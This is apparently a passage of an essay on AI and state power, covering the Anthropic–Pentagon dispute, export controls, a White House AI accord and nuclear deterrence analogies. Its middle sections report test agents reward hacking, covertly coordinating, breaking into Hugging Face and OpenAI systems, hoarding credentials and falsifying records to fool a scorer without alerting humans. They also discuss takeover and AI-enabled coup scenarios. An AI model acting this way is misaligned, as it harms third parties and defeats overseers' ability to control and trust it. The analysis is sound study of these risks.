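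The rulings conflict only in part. The judges in Washington said they did not dispute Lin's conclusions, and they were applying a different statute, which they read as not requiring a bad motive. But they also rejected Anthropic's claims that the Pentagon had violated its rights to free speech and due process, while Lin had accepted such claims in her case. Katsas's reasoning also suggests a dependence that does not appear in the contract terms. Anthropic cannot interfere with a model that the Pentagon already runs, but it decides what the next version will refuse to do. The Pentagon could keep the old version, but it would fall behind within months. A military that wants frontier AI therefore needs a continuing relationship with a company that trains it. The army did not depend on DuPont in this way, since General Electric took over the same reactors when DuPont left Hanford in 1946.

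On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the judges had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

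Whatever the courts decide, neither side got what it wanted. Anthropic kept its two restrictions but lost the Pentagon as a customer, and the Pentagon did not get an unrestricted Claude. The Pentagon also could not drop Anthropic immediately. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while it barred other contractors from using it. The ban was also narrower than Hegseth had announced. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* lists assurances that government lawyers gave the California court, including that contractors could keep using Claude for work outside the Pentagon. When Lin ruled in August, the government was discussing how to work with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos.

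### Stopping a release

The government affected Anthropic far more in June, when it used export control. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, alongside a more restricted model, Mythos 5. On 12 June the government directed Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not quickly check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

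Anthropic and the administration disagree about the reason for the directive. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had told senior officials that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to produce information useful for cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the technique had turned up only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that he had refused. A source close to Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to comply and no earlier warning of a national security threat. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, partly because the directive, by Anthropic's account, gave no details of the danger. *US Govt Orders Anthropic To Suspend Foreign Access To Fable 5*, a news report, notes that Anthropic had just called for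 a global framework that would let governments pause the deployment of dangerous models.

With a letter, the commerce secretary temporarily took away a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5.1, on 1 September, according to the technology site 9to5Mac.

The directive showed that the government could halt a model without any AI law, by using rules for goods that cross borders. Ten days earlier, Ferguson (2026) had written in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that only financial and physical limits constrained the AI race, because the American government had deliberately chosen not to regulate. This was a fair description of AI law, though the directive soon made it out of date as a description of the government's power. In March the White House had asked Congress not to create any new body to regulate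 AI, and an order that Trump signed on 2 June merely invited companies to submit powerful models for review 30 days before release.

OpenAI restricted its own releases later in the year. In early September it classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability on its own scale. It released the model first to a limited set of organisations, then more widely in a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. Only a small group of testers could use the model's full capabilities. At the end of the month the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved plans to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its operators had authorised.

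These were cautious decisions, but OpenAI wrote the scale, made the measurements and chose who would get access. A government would normally treat decisions about who may hold advanced tools for breaking into computer networks as foreign policy. OpenAI could also reverse its decisions, and would have a commercial reason to do so if a rival released a comparable model.

### The White House accord

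On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised four layers of control:

1. Internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use.
2. An internal team to check that these controls work.
3. An external auditor or evaluator to check them independently.
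4. An independent committee of the board to review the audits and see that the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that it has no legal force, provides for no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that at a meeting in early December the signatories agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They also aim to hold the first board committee meetings by that date.

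Ferguson quotes the political scientist Andy Hall, who thinks self-regulation has worked in America when it had four things: independent experts, consequences for staying out, broad participation and an outside authority to back it up. Nuclear power had all four after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, when every American nuclear utility joined a common safety institute backed by a federal regulator.

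The accord's provision for independent experts is reasonably good, though each company apparently chooses its own auditor and nobody has yet said what the auditor must test. A company faces no penalty for staying out. Most of the leading American laboratories have signed, but no Chinese ones have, and neither have Microsoft or Amazon. An outside authority may be emerging. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is investigating several AI companies. A government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is also considering how existing liability law might apply. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says that the task force should report within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, which means by about the beginning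 of February.

The 1922 naval treaty is a poor guide for a foreign government trying to predict what American companies will do, because it bound states that owned their battleships. Before offering Beijing a limit on AI training, Washington would need a way to hold American companies to it.

### What the state can do to a company

The American government has several instruments for this, and they differ a good deal in what they can achieve.

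| Instrument | What the government can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Refuse to buy, set contract terms, exclude a firm from defence supply chains | The firm can live on other customers |
| Export control | Cut off foreign governments, companies and individuals | Sacrifices foreign sales and influence |
| Compulsory orders | Make a firm put government orders first | May not extend to retraining a model |
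| Classification | Keep government research secret | Does not reach a firm's own research |
| Nationalisation | Take over weights, chips and buildings | Needs Congress and compensation, and staff can resign |

The June directive is the clearest demonstration of export control. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it an escalation in the use of such controls and advises companies to consider whether they need to know their users' nationality. A company that knew could obey a similar order without shutting out Americans, which would make such orders more precise and probably more tempting to issue.

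The Defense Production Act is harder to assess, because Hegseth threatened to use it but did not. The act clearly allows the government to put its orders ahead of other customers' for a product that a company already sells. Claude without restrictions is arguably a different product that Anthropic would have to make, and a court might also ask whether the government can force a company to train a model to say things. The government's case would be stronger if the dispute concerned only the wording of a contract.

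Classification worked for the bomb because Congress passed an unusually broad law in 1946. It made information about the design of nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even a private citizen with no government contract. Ordinary secrecy rules cover only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so they don't apply to a company's AI research unless the company is working for the government. Congress could pass a similar law for AI. There was no nuclear industry to object in 1946, but a law for AI would shut down an existing industry's publications and much of its trade.

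American governments have occasionally taken over whole industries. Woodrow Wilson put the railways under federal control in December 1917, with authority from Congress, and the government returned them in 1920. Harry Truman seized the steel mills during the Korean War to prevent a strike, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that he could not do so on his own authority. A seized AI laboratory would be harder to run than a seized railway. Officials could take the model weights quickly, but they could not force researchers to stay. If they left, the next model might be late or less capable.

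The government is much better at stopping a company than at directing it. It can block a sale within hours. But if a company does not want to build a model the government wants, the government has to find another company that will, as the Pentagon set out to do. Competition among laboratories therefore strengthens the government's position. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers to choose from, which he could not have said if Anthropic had been the only one.

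### Chinese companies

China's leading developers are mostly private too. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Moonshot is a start-up with outside investors. They compete with each other for staff and users much as American laboratories do, rather than working together in a single state program like the Manhattan Project.

Chinese companies are much less able than American ones to refuse their government. Since 2023 companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to register with the authorities and pass a security assessment. A 2017 law obliges all organisations to assist state intelligence work. State funds have bought small stakes in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba, with unusual rights such as a board seat. In 2020 regulators halted the stock-market listing of Ant Group, a finance company, days after its founder Jack Ma criticised them in a speech. A company that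 publicly refused the Chinese army what Anthropic refused the Pentagon could not expect to win in court.

The Chinese government could therefore bind its companies to an international agreement more easily than the US government could, although other states would find it harder to learn whether the companies had complied. The Chinese government's power over its companies is still mainly the power to stop them from doing things. It can order a laboratory to work for the army, but an order cannot make the laboratory catch up with OpenAI. It also cannot recall the model weights that Chinese companies have already published.

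### Whether a company can be a pole

Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who runs the consultancy Eurasia Group, argued in *The Technopolar Moment* (2021) that the largest technology companies had become geopolitical actors in their own right. He thought they exercised a kind of sovereignty over digital space because they write its rules and run the systems that everyone else depends on. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, for example, Facebook and Twitter locked a sitting president out of his accounts. A stronger example came in 2022, when Elon Musk influenced a military operation between two states by declining to extend his Starlink satellite service near Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on Russian warships.

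Stephen Walt, a realist scholar of international relations, replied in *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021) that states would remain the main actors. They control territory and armed force, and companies do not. A company needs a state's courts to enforce its contracts and a state's police to protect its buildings. It also has to obey whoever governs the place where its staff live.

Walt is right about polarity, because AI companies are not great powers. Waltz's list of what makes a great power included population and territory, resources, economic capability, military strength and political competence. An AI company has economic capability and sometimes competence. Its data centres cannot leave the country and depend on the public grid. In June 2026 an AI company had to withdraw its main product worldwide because of a letter from a commerce secretary. This is strong evidence for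 Walt's view, since no first-rank power has ever had to do that because of a letter from another government.

Bremmer's weaker claim, that companies now make decisions of the kind states used to make, is much harder to dismiss. But these decisions do not necessarily reduce the power of the state where the company is based. When Washington cut off access to Fable 5, users in Germany and Brazil lost it without having any say. From their point of view, American companies had given the American government a tool it would not otherwise have had.

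The state's advantage also depends on its ability to do without the company. The Pentagon wanted months to replace one model it had used for about a year. If a government came to rely on one company's AI for tax collection, intelligence analysis and cyber defence, a threat to shut that company down would lose much of its force. Having several competing suppliers would reduce this danger, but the competition might not last if AI research speeds up enough for the leader to leave the others behind.

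The East India Company is the best historical example of private strategic power. Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 as a trading company with private shareholders. In 1765 it acquired the right to collect taxes in Bengal, one of the richest provinces of the Mughal empire, and by the early 1800s it had about 200,000 soldiers, more than the British army had in peacetime. It made war and signed treaties, and for decades it was the strongest power in India.

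The East India Company could act so freely largely because it was far from London. A letter from London took around six months to reach Calcutta by sail, so directors and ministers often learned of a war after it had begun. The company also had its own tax revenue and army. A frontier AI company has neither, and its government can contact it immediately. Even with those advantages, the East India Company did not become a separate pole of power. It held its monopoly by royal charter and relied on the Royal Navy against France, and the French treated its conquests as gains for Britain.

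Parliament took control of the East India Company slowly, and usually when the company was in trouble. After a financial crisis in 1772, the company needed a government loan of £1.4 million, and Parliament attached conditions. An act of 1784 put its political decisions under a government board, and in 1813 it lost its monopoly of trade with India. The Crown took over its territory and army in 1858, after the great rebellion of 1857. The process took 86 years from the 1772 crisis, partly because many members of Parliament held the company's stock.

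That kind of political influence is a more realistic goal for AI companies than independence. Ferguson reports that Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, raised more than $125 million in a year to oppose AI rules. A company that can shape its government's policy has little need to rival it. Other states would then face a great power whose decisions about AI partly reflect the interests of a few shareholders.

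## AI systems that act on their own

When scholars count the great powers, they treat every weapon as part of its owner's strength. A missile in a North Dakota silo counts as American power because it does nothing until an American launches it. The fifth lesson, that a government controls its weapons by controlling people, also depends on weapons doing nothing until a person uses them.

AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, break this assumption in two ways. If they don't do what their holder wants, the holder is weaker than a count of its models and chips suggests. If they do everything the holder wants, including things people would have refused to do, the holder may be stronger than any past ruler with similar resources.

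Alignment is the degree to which an AI system's aims and conduct match what its developers or users intend. People usually discuss it as a safety problem, but it also determines who holds the power that a model confers. A government may buy a model that still follows its developer's rules. An insider might secretly train a model to favour him. A model might also pursue something that nobody chose, in which case no one effectively controls its abilities.

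### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI ran cybersecurity tests on several of its models. It launched tens of thousands of agents, told each to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw, and meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. The test's creators estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were impossible because the specified flaw could not be used to break in.

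OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), both published on 26 August, largely agree about what happened next. About 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. From 11 to 13 July, about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. They ran their own code on dozens of its servers and took some private data. Agents then attacked OpenAI, and by 19 July they had administrator access to one of its research clusters.

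No person had told them to do any of this. METR read the agents' written reasoning and concluded that most of them attacked Hugging Face to learn how OpenAI would score their work. Within hours they had found a shortcut to the correct answers, but they expected an automatic check to reject answers obtained that way. OpenAI was not running such a check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. (The War on the Rocks essay infers from the break-in that the assigned task "was not impossible after all". In fact the agents had got hold of the answers without making the impossible tasks any more solvable.)

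The agents were surprisingly well organised. Some assigned work to others, and METR traced the assignments of nine of 30 randomly chosen agents to a single coordinator. Others gave up their chance of completing their own task to gather information for the rest. Many wrote that attacking Hugging Face went beyond their instructions. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, and another carried on but decided not to delete or restart the company's servers. None alerted a human, and METR found at most six that considered doing so.

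OpenAI was slow to understand what its agents were doing. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled an outage in early July did not grasp what this meant. They rebuilt the affected system, which happened to erase the messages, and testing resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such missed warnings. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July, nine days after the attack had begun in earnest.

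For those nine days, a leading AI developer was the source of an attack it did not know about. If the target had been a Chinese ministry, the Chinese government would have had to guess whether the US government had ordered the attack, and the US government could not have given an informed answer.

### How far the evidence goes

METR notes that agents from companies other than OpenAI have also set up unauthorised message boards. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic had disclosed that its models broke into three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. In September, according to the Press Trust of India, an OpenAI agent in training got around internet restrictions and asked an outside chatbot questions. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed American government websites over the summer.

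OpenAI traced the July incident to four patterns. The agents looked for unintended ways to get a high score (reward hacking), persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission, and adopted goals from one another. The persistence mattered a great deal. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

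All four patterns seem like faults that a company could fix, and OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test. According to its technical report, quoted by CyberScoop, the tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold with the software and instructions that ordinary ChatGPT users get. OpenAI made this measurement itself. The result is reassuring for those users, but less so for a military that wants a model for hacking and would therefore want some of the safeguards removed. Newer models may also behave worse without them. According to The Next Web, AISI tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra in simulation with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The model carried out an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its assignment, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

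None of this shows an AI system seeking power for its own sake. In July the agents were trying to get a passing score. About 7 per cent of the agent records that METR examined contained falsified entries, but all the falsified entries it found were small tests, and the agents said they were trying to fool the automatic scorer. METR found only rare and weak signs that the agents wanted to deceive people.

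However, OpenAI reports that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the "collective". METR analyzed 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and found that 66 had a broad interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. This is limited power-seeking, since the access was a means to a goal that the test had set. But an agent with a more ambitious goal would have the same reason to acquire access.

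The investigation also had limits. OpenAI set the period that METR could examine. It could also redact the report, although METR says nothing important to the conclusions was withheld beyond what the report notes. METR could not run the internal research model that accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents involved. METR had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the text because there was so much of it. That model had also taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it gave a misleading account.

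### AI as an actor in its own right

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, draws a more alarming conclusion in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects that by about the end of February 2027, frontier agents will be able to run a hidden operation inside an AI company. It could recruit newer models as the company built them and weaken the systems meant to detect it. As the company handed more work to its AI, the agents could come to control the development of future models. By then, governments and armies might also depend on those models.

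The events of July made Cotra's first step easier to believe. The later steps require agents to cooperate for months or years towards a goal of their own, which nobody has observed. A commenter on her post suggested that "rogue agency" might be the wrong description of a system that is only trying very hard to finish its task. The distinction matters because an agent whose goal is a score has no reason to continue a hidden operation once it has been scored.

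An AI system would need much more than a hidden operation to become a pole. The July agents controlled no chips or electricity. Early on 12 July a large share of them, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day, and OpenAI later deactivated and encrypted the research model. To count as a pole, an AI system would have to hold territory, or at least data centres and power stations, against people trying to shut it down. AI companies are not poles either, for much the same reason.

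An AI system would more plausibly gain influence inside an existing great power. Foreign governments would still see the same army and economy, and scholars would count the same number of poles. But they would mispredict that state's behaviour, because its decisions would no longer reflect its government's interests.

Even much smaller failures make AI strength hard to measure. If one warhead in ten is a dud, planners can launch more to compensate. Copies of the same AI model are less independent, so whatever makes one fail may make many fail at once. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack and were still active, and more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. A state that relied on a million copies of one model could not assume that only a fixed fraction would fail.

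### Agents that obey completely

Perfectly obedient AI systems would create a different problem, because they would not refuse orders as soldiers sometimes do. In August 1991 the plotters who tried to depose Mikhail Gorbachev included the Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB. But commanders of their special forces would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

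Rulers have always needed soldiers to fight, officials to administer and workers to keep the economy running. This limits rulers' power, because these people can refuse to cooperate. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this check by doing their work instead. The change could come gradually and for respectable reasons, since each replacement might save money or speed up a decision.

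They identify three routes to such a seizure of power. A head of state or company executive could deploy AI systems that are openly loyal to him or her. Someone with access to training could instead give the systems a secret loyalty, which might pass to their successors if AI builds them. A small group could also keep the most capable models to itself and use them to plan, hack and design weapons, while its opponents had nothing comparable. The number of copies the group could run would still depend on the chips it had.

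Their argument is mainly about coups within one country, but it also applies to hegemony, the dominance of one state over others. The East India Company's army consisted mostly of Indians, and in 1857 most of the Indian regiments in its Bengal army mutinied. A state that could police and administer foreign territory with obedient machines would need fewer of its own citizens and fewer local collaborators, so it would be slower to exhaust itself in the way Waltz expected of dominant powers. It would still need the machines and the money to maintain them.

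A ruler who cannot know in advance which units will refuse an order has some reason to be careful. Obedient AI would remove that uncertainty. Human refusal is not a dependable check in individual cases, though. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but other units carried out the order.

Developers could also train AI to refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want models that follow the law and will not help anyone seize power. They also want audits for secret loyalties and access for more than one institution. Training AI to refuse might improve on human refusal, since every copy of a model would apply the same rule and no commander could look for a more compliant one. But the rule is difficult to keep in place. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over restrictions the Pentagon wanted removed, and anyone who holds a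 model's weights can try to train its refusals away.

AI can already write code and draft orders, but it cannot yet do physical work such as searching houses or guarding a city, which would require large numbers of robots. A ruler could therefore do without many analysts and clerks long before he could do without infantry. His continued need for soldiers makes the danger less immediate, but if he needs fewer people overall, he can more easily choose loyal ones and pay them well.

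The July incident suggests a further objection, that nobody yet knows how to build agents that obey completely. A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that a plotter would have to trust AI to seize power for him, and could not easily use people to keep it under control. His coup would therefore give misaligned AI a chance to take power for itself. This would deter a careful plotter, but one who overestimated his control would go ahead, and the danger would be greater for everyone.

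### Mercenaries, Mamluks and automatic launch systems

Rulers have often relied on soldiers whose loyalty was uncertain. In fifteenth-century Italy, cities hired mercenary captains to fight their wars. Milan's short-lived republic hired Francesco Sforza to fight Venice, but he changed sides in 1448, besieged Milan, and entered it as its duke in 1450. Milan had counted his army as part of its own strength, and a government might do the same with AI systems it does not fully control.

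But Milan knew roughly what Sforza wanted, because mercenaries wanted money, land and titles. So an employer could try to outbid his rivals or pay two captains to watch each other. AI agents don't work for pay, and their developers can be wrong about what they are pursuing. OpenAI's agents spent days trying to pass a check that did not exist. Sforza is a better precedent for an AI company than for an AI model, since a company has interests of its own and can take its services elsewhere.

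The Mamluks are closer to AI agents because their masters tried to produce loyalty through training. They were slave soldiers, mostly boys bought from the steppe north of the Black Sea and raised in barracks far from their families. The Egyptian sultan al-Salih Ayyub built a strong regiment of them in the 1240s. He died in 1249, and the following year his Mamluks killed his son and heir. Mamluk sultans then ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

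Al-Salih's training made the Mamluks loyal to him and to one another, but not to his heir. The July agents similarly set aside their own tasks to help their "peers". OpenAI thinks this behaviour began in training where agents were supposed to work together, then spread to situations where they were not.

The comparison fails on ambition, because the Mamluks wanted to rule and the July agents showed no comparable desire. The Mamluks also already had weapons, horses and a place in the state, while the agents ran on hardware that other people could switch off. Developers can test copies of a model thousands of times and retrain it, which no sultan could do with a soldier. On the other hand, a regiment of Mamluks took years to train, while a developer can start thousands of agents in an afternoon. Rival Mamluk factions also kept one another in check, while copies of one model might not.

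Automatic launch systems are the nearest nuclear precedent. The Soviet Union built Perimeter to pass launch authority down the chain of command if an attack cut off its leaders, and Russia reportedly still maintains it. The Modern War Institute essay also cites a 2022 North Korean statement that a nuclear strike would follow automatically if an enemy attack endangered its command system. A leader who adopts such a system gives up some control to make retaliation more certain.

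Perimeter could fail disastrously, for instance by responding to a false alarm, but it would still be following a procedure its owners had chosen. It could not find a new objective or enlist other machines. It therefore still counts as part of its owners' power, which may not be true of an agent that can choose its own methods. Perimeter is a better precedent for obedient AI than for disobedient AI, because it reduces the number of people who can refuse an order.

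### What a shared fear does to an arms race

In an ordinary arms race, each side fears what the other will do with its weapons. If states also fear losing control of AI, each has reason to worry about its own programme, and about its rival's even when the rival means no harm. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, uses three standard games from game theory to describe the possible situations. The games differ in how large the danger is and who creates it.

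Suppose two states can each race to build advanced AI or slow down. A state values racing alone at 4, both slowing at 3, both racing at 2, and slowing alone at 1. If there is no risk of losing control of the AI, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each state does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both slowed. Now suppose losing control would subtract 20 from the outcome's value for each state, whichever state caused it. At a 10 per cent risk, racing alone is worth 4 − 0.10 × 20 = 2, which is less than the 3 from slowing together.

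| Risk if one state races | Risk if both race | Best choice for each state | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | Race | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 4% | 10% | Race only if the other slows | Chicken |
| 10% | 12% | Race only if the other races | Stag Hunt |
| 10% | 20% | Slow | No dilemma |

These values are only illustrative, but they show that fear can have different effects. In Chicken, each state wants the other to be the one that slows. In the Stag Hunt, both will slow if each is confident that the other will, so verification and trust become very valuable. When a second racer adds enough danger, each state should slow even if its rival does not.

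Kluth thinks the game of Chicken fits the current AI race, and he connects it with Thomas Schelling's image of two enemies holding matches in a room full of petrol. The comparison is imperfect because, in Schelling's account of brinkmanship, a state deliberately raises the shared risk to make its opponent back down, while AI developers mostly create risk as a by-product of trying to get ahead. They could therefore reduce the risk without giving up a threat they wanted to make.

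A shared fear can also make rivals help each other, as when the United States shared its nuclear weapon locks with the Soviet Union. A method for aligning AI is harder to share, because a rival that can control its AI agents better can also use them for more, whereas the locks made Soviet bombs safer without making them more powerful. The Modern War Institute essay suggests a narrower form of restraint: nuclear powers would agree not to tamper with AI connected to one another's nuclear forces, because tampering might damage whatever keeps that AI aligned.

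All of this depends on how large governments believe the risk is. If one government puts it at 10 and 20 per cent, it will slow down regardless of what its rival does. If the other puts it at 1 and 2 per cent, it will race, and the cautious state will fall behind while still bearing the risk. Kluth quotes Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI wins", which ignores the possibility that the winner cannot control what it has built. If progress on alignment convinced both governments that the lower figures were right, it would make each of them safer but also put them back in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

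## Power to deter and power to dominate

A state has good reason to race towards advanced AI if it fears that a rival would use the technology to dominate everyone else. Nuclear weapons raised the same fear in 1945, but they have been far better at protecting their owners than at giving them control over other states. The sixth lesson draws on that record: it is easier to deter with overwhelming weapons than to conquer with them.

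Deterrence means threatening harm to stop an opponent from acting. Compellence, a term Schelling coined, means threatening harm to make an opponent act or give something up. Compellence is usually harder because a government that gives in has to retreat in public. A government that is deterred only has to do nothing, and can claim it never meant to act.

### Why the bomb favours the defender

Until 1945, an attacker normally had to defeat a country's armed forces before it could destroy the country's cities. With nuclear weapons, a state that is losing a war can still destroy the winner's cities. Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, called this the nuclear revolution. He argued that it had made military victory pointless in a war between nuclear powers, and Waltz reached much the same conclusion.

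Their argument requires both sides to have a second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate. The United States spreads its weapons among underground silos, submarines and bombers. Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks, and Britain relies entirely on submarines.

Once a state can be sure of retaliating, extra warheads add little. Suppose 50 warheads would destroy everything an enemy could not bear to lose. A state that expects 200 of its warheads to survive an attack gains almost nothing by raising that number to 400. Its enemy gains nothing from a larger arsenal either, unless the new weapons can destroy the 200 before launch. China relied on a few hundred warheads for decades while the superpowers had tens of thousands.

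On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, explained why this favours the defender of the status quo. In disputes between nuclear powers, the advantage goes less to the stronger side than to the side willing to run the greater risk of nuclear war. That is usually the defender, because a government cares more about its own territory and survival than an outsider cares about taking them away. By Winter-Levy's estimate, the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but this gives the United States little leverage over anything Russia considers vital.

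### What the American monopoly failed to win

The years from 1945 to 1949 are a harder test of the lesson, because the Soviet Union had no bomb to retaliate with. Washington still got little from Moscow. James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, went to a conference in London in September 1945 hoping that the bomb would make Soviet diplomats easier to deal with. Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, joked about whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his pocket, and the conference broke up without agreement. Over the next three years the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan and tightened its hold on eastern Europe, and communists seized power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948.

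In June 1948, Stalin blockaded West Berlin. Truman sent B-29s, the type of bomber that had bombed Hiroshima, to Britain, but these aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. Stalin lifted the blockade only in May 1949, after an airlift had kept the city supplied for almost eleven months. The one apparent success of the American nuclear monopoly was in Iran, which Soviet troops left in May 1946. Truman later claimed to have sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no trace of it.

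The United States held back partly because it had few bombs and because the Soviet army could have responded to an atomic attack by overrunning western Europe. Winter-Levy adds that American leaders did not think the public would tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack, and did not want the world to see them as the aggressor.

An AI monopoly might escape some of these limits. Its owner could run as many copies of a model as its chips allowed, and voters would probably object less to a cyberattack on an air-defence network than to burning a city. The American nuclear monopoly is therefore weaker evidence about AI than it first appears, because the United States had only a few dozen weapons and was reluctant to use them.

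### The record of nuclear threats

In *Standoffs*, a chapter of their book on nuclear coercion, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann (2017) examined 210 compellent threats that states made between 1918 and 2001. States sometimes made threats jointly, so the data contain 242 challenger-target pairs. The challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of these pairs. A threat counted as a success only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force.

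| Pairs of challenger and target | Threats that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Challenger has nuclear weapons | 20% |
| Challenger has none | 32% |
| Only the challenger has nuclear weapons | 16% |
| All other pairs | 33% |

Sechser and Fuhrmann found that nuclear challengers were no more successful than other challengers, even after accounting for the stakes, conventional strength and other factors. They attribute this partly to the weapons' limits, since a nuclear weapon can destroy a disputed city but cannot capture it or rescue hostages. Using one would also bring a severe international backlash, and the challenger's own survival is rarely at stake. Argentina refused to leave the Falklands in 1982 even though Britain had nuclear weapons, and the American arsenal did not secure the release of the embassy hostages in Tehran.

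Matthew Kroenig, Hans Noel and Miriam Krieger drew the opposite conclusion from the same data in Good Authority's *Why nuclear superiority matters for compellence* (2014). They calculated that nuclear-armed states made a compellent threat about once in every 1,000 opportunities, versus once in 16,000 for other states. So nuclear-armed states won more often because they tried more often. All 49 of their threats since 1945 were against states with fewer nuclear weapons or none.

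The difference in how often states made threats is not very persuasive. Nuclear powers include most of the states with large armed forces and interests far from home, which would have led them to make more threats anyway. In 42 of the 49 cases, the target had no nuclear weapons, and the United States, for example, hardly needed its own to intimidate Panama. The absence of threats against states with larger arsenals is more interesting, but it looks like evidence for deterrence.

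*Roundtable XI-15* (Trager, Beardsley and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the whole book and raised other problems. Beardsley pointed out that failing to find an effect does not prove there is none. Ten successes in 49 attempts are statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 11 to 34 per cent, even if we treat the attempts as independent. They are not independent, because the 1998 demand that Serbia stop ethnic cleansing in Kosovo counts three times, once each for the United States, Britain and France. Beardsley also noted that states with better weapons may demand more, which would lower their success rate even if the weapons were useful.

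The best criticism is that most of these threats did not involve nuclear weapons. In the working paper *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) looked for cases in which a state threatened nuclear use, openly or tacitly, to change the status quo. They found only ten since 1945, of which three plausibly succeeded: the American threat to Japan in 1945, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969.

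Downes and Glaser explain the mixed record by what the target knew beforehand. In most crises, both sides know about each other's arsenals from the start. Governments that are likely to give way do so early, so those that remain in the dispute are unusually determined, and superior weapons do not predict the winner. If the weapon comes as a surprise, as in their example of Japan in 1945, the target has to revise its calculations mid-conflict, and a large advantage should matter much more.

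A weapon that AI helped invent would probably be a surprise too, so this finding is more relevant to AI than the average success rate is. But Japan is a single, extreme case. The United States used the bomb twice, against a country that had already lost most of its navy and could not retaliate. The Soviet Union also entered the war against Japan between the two bombings.

### Arsenals were less safe than they looked

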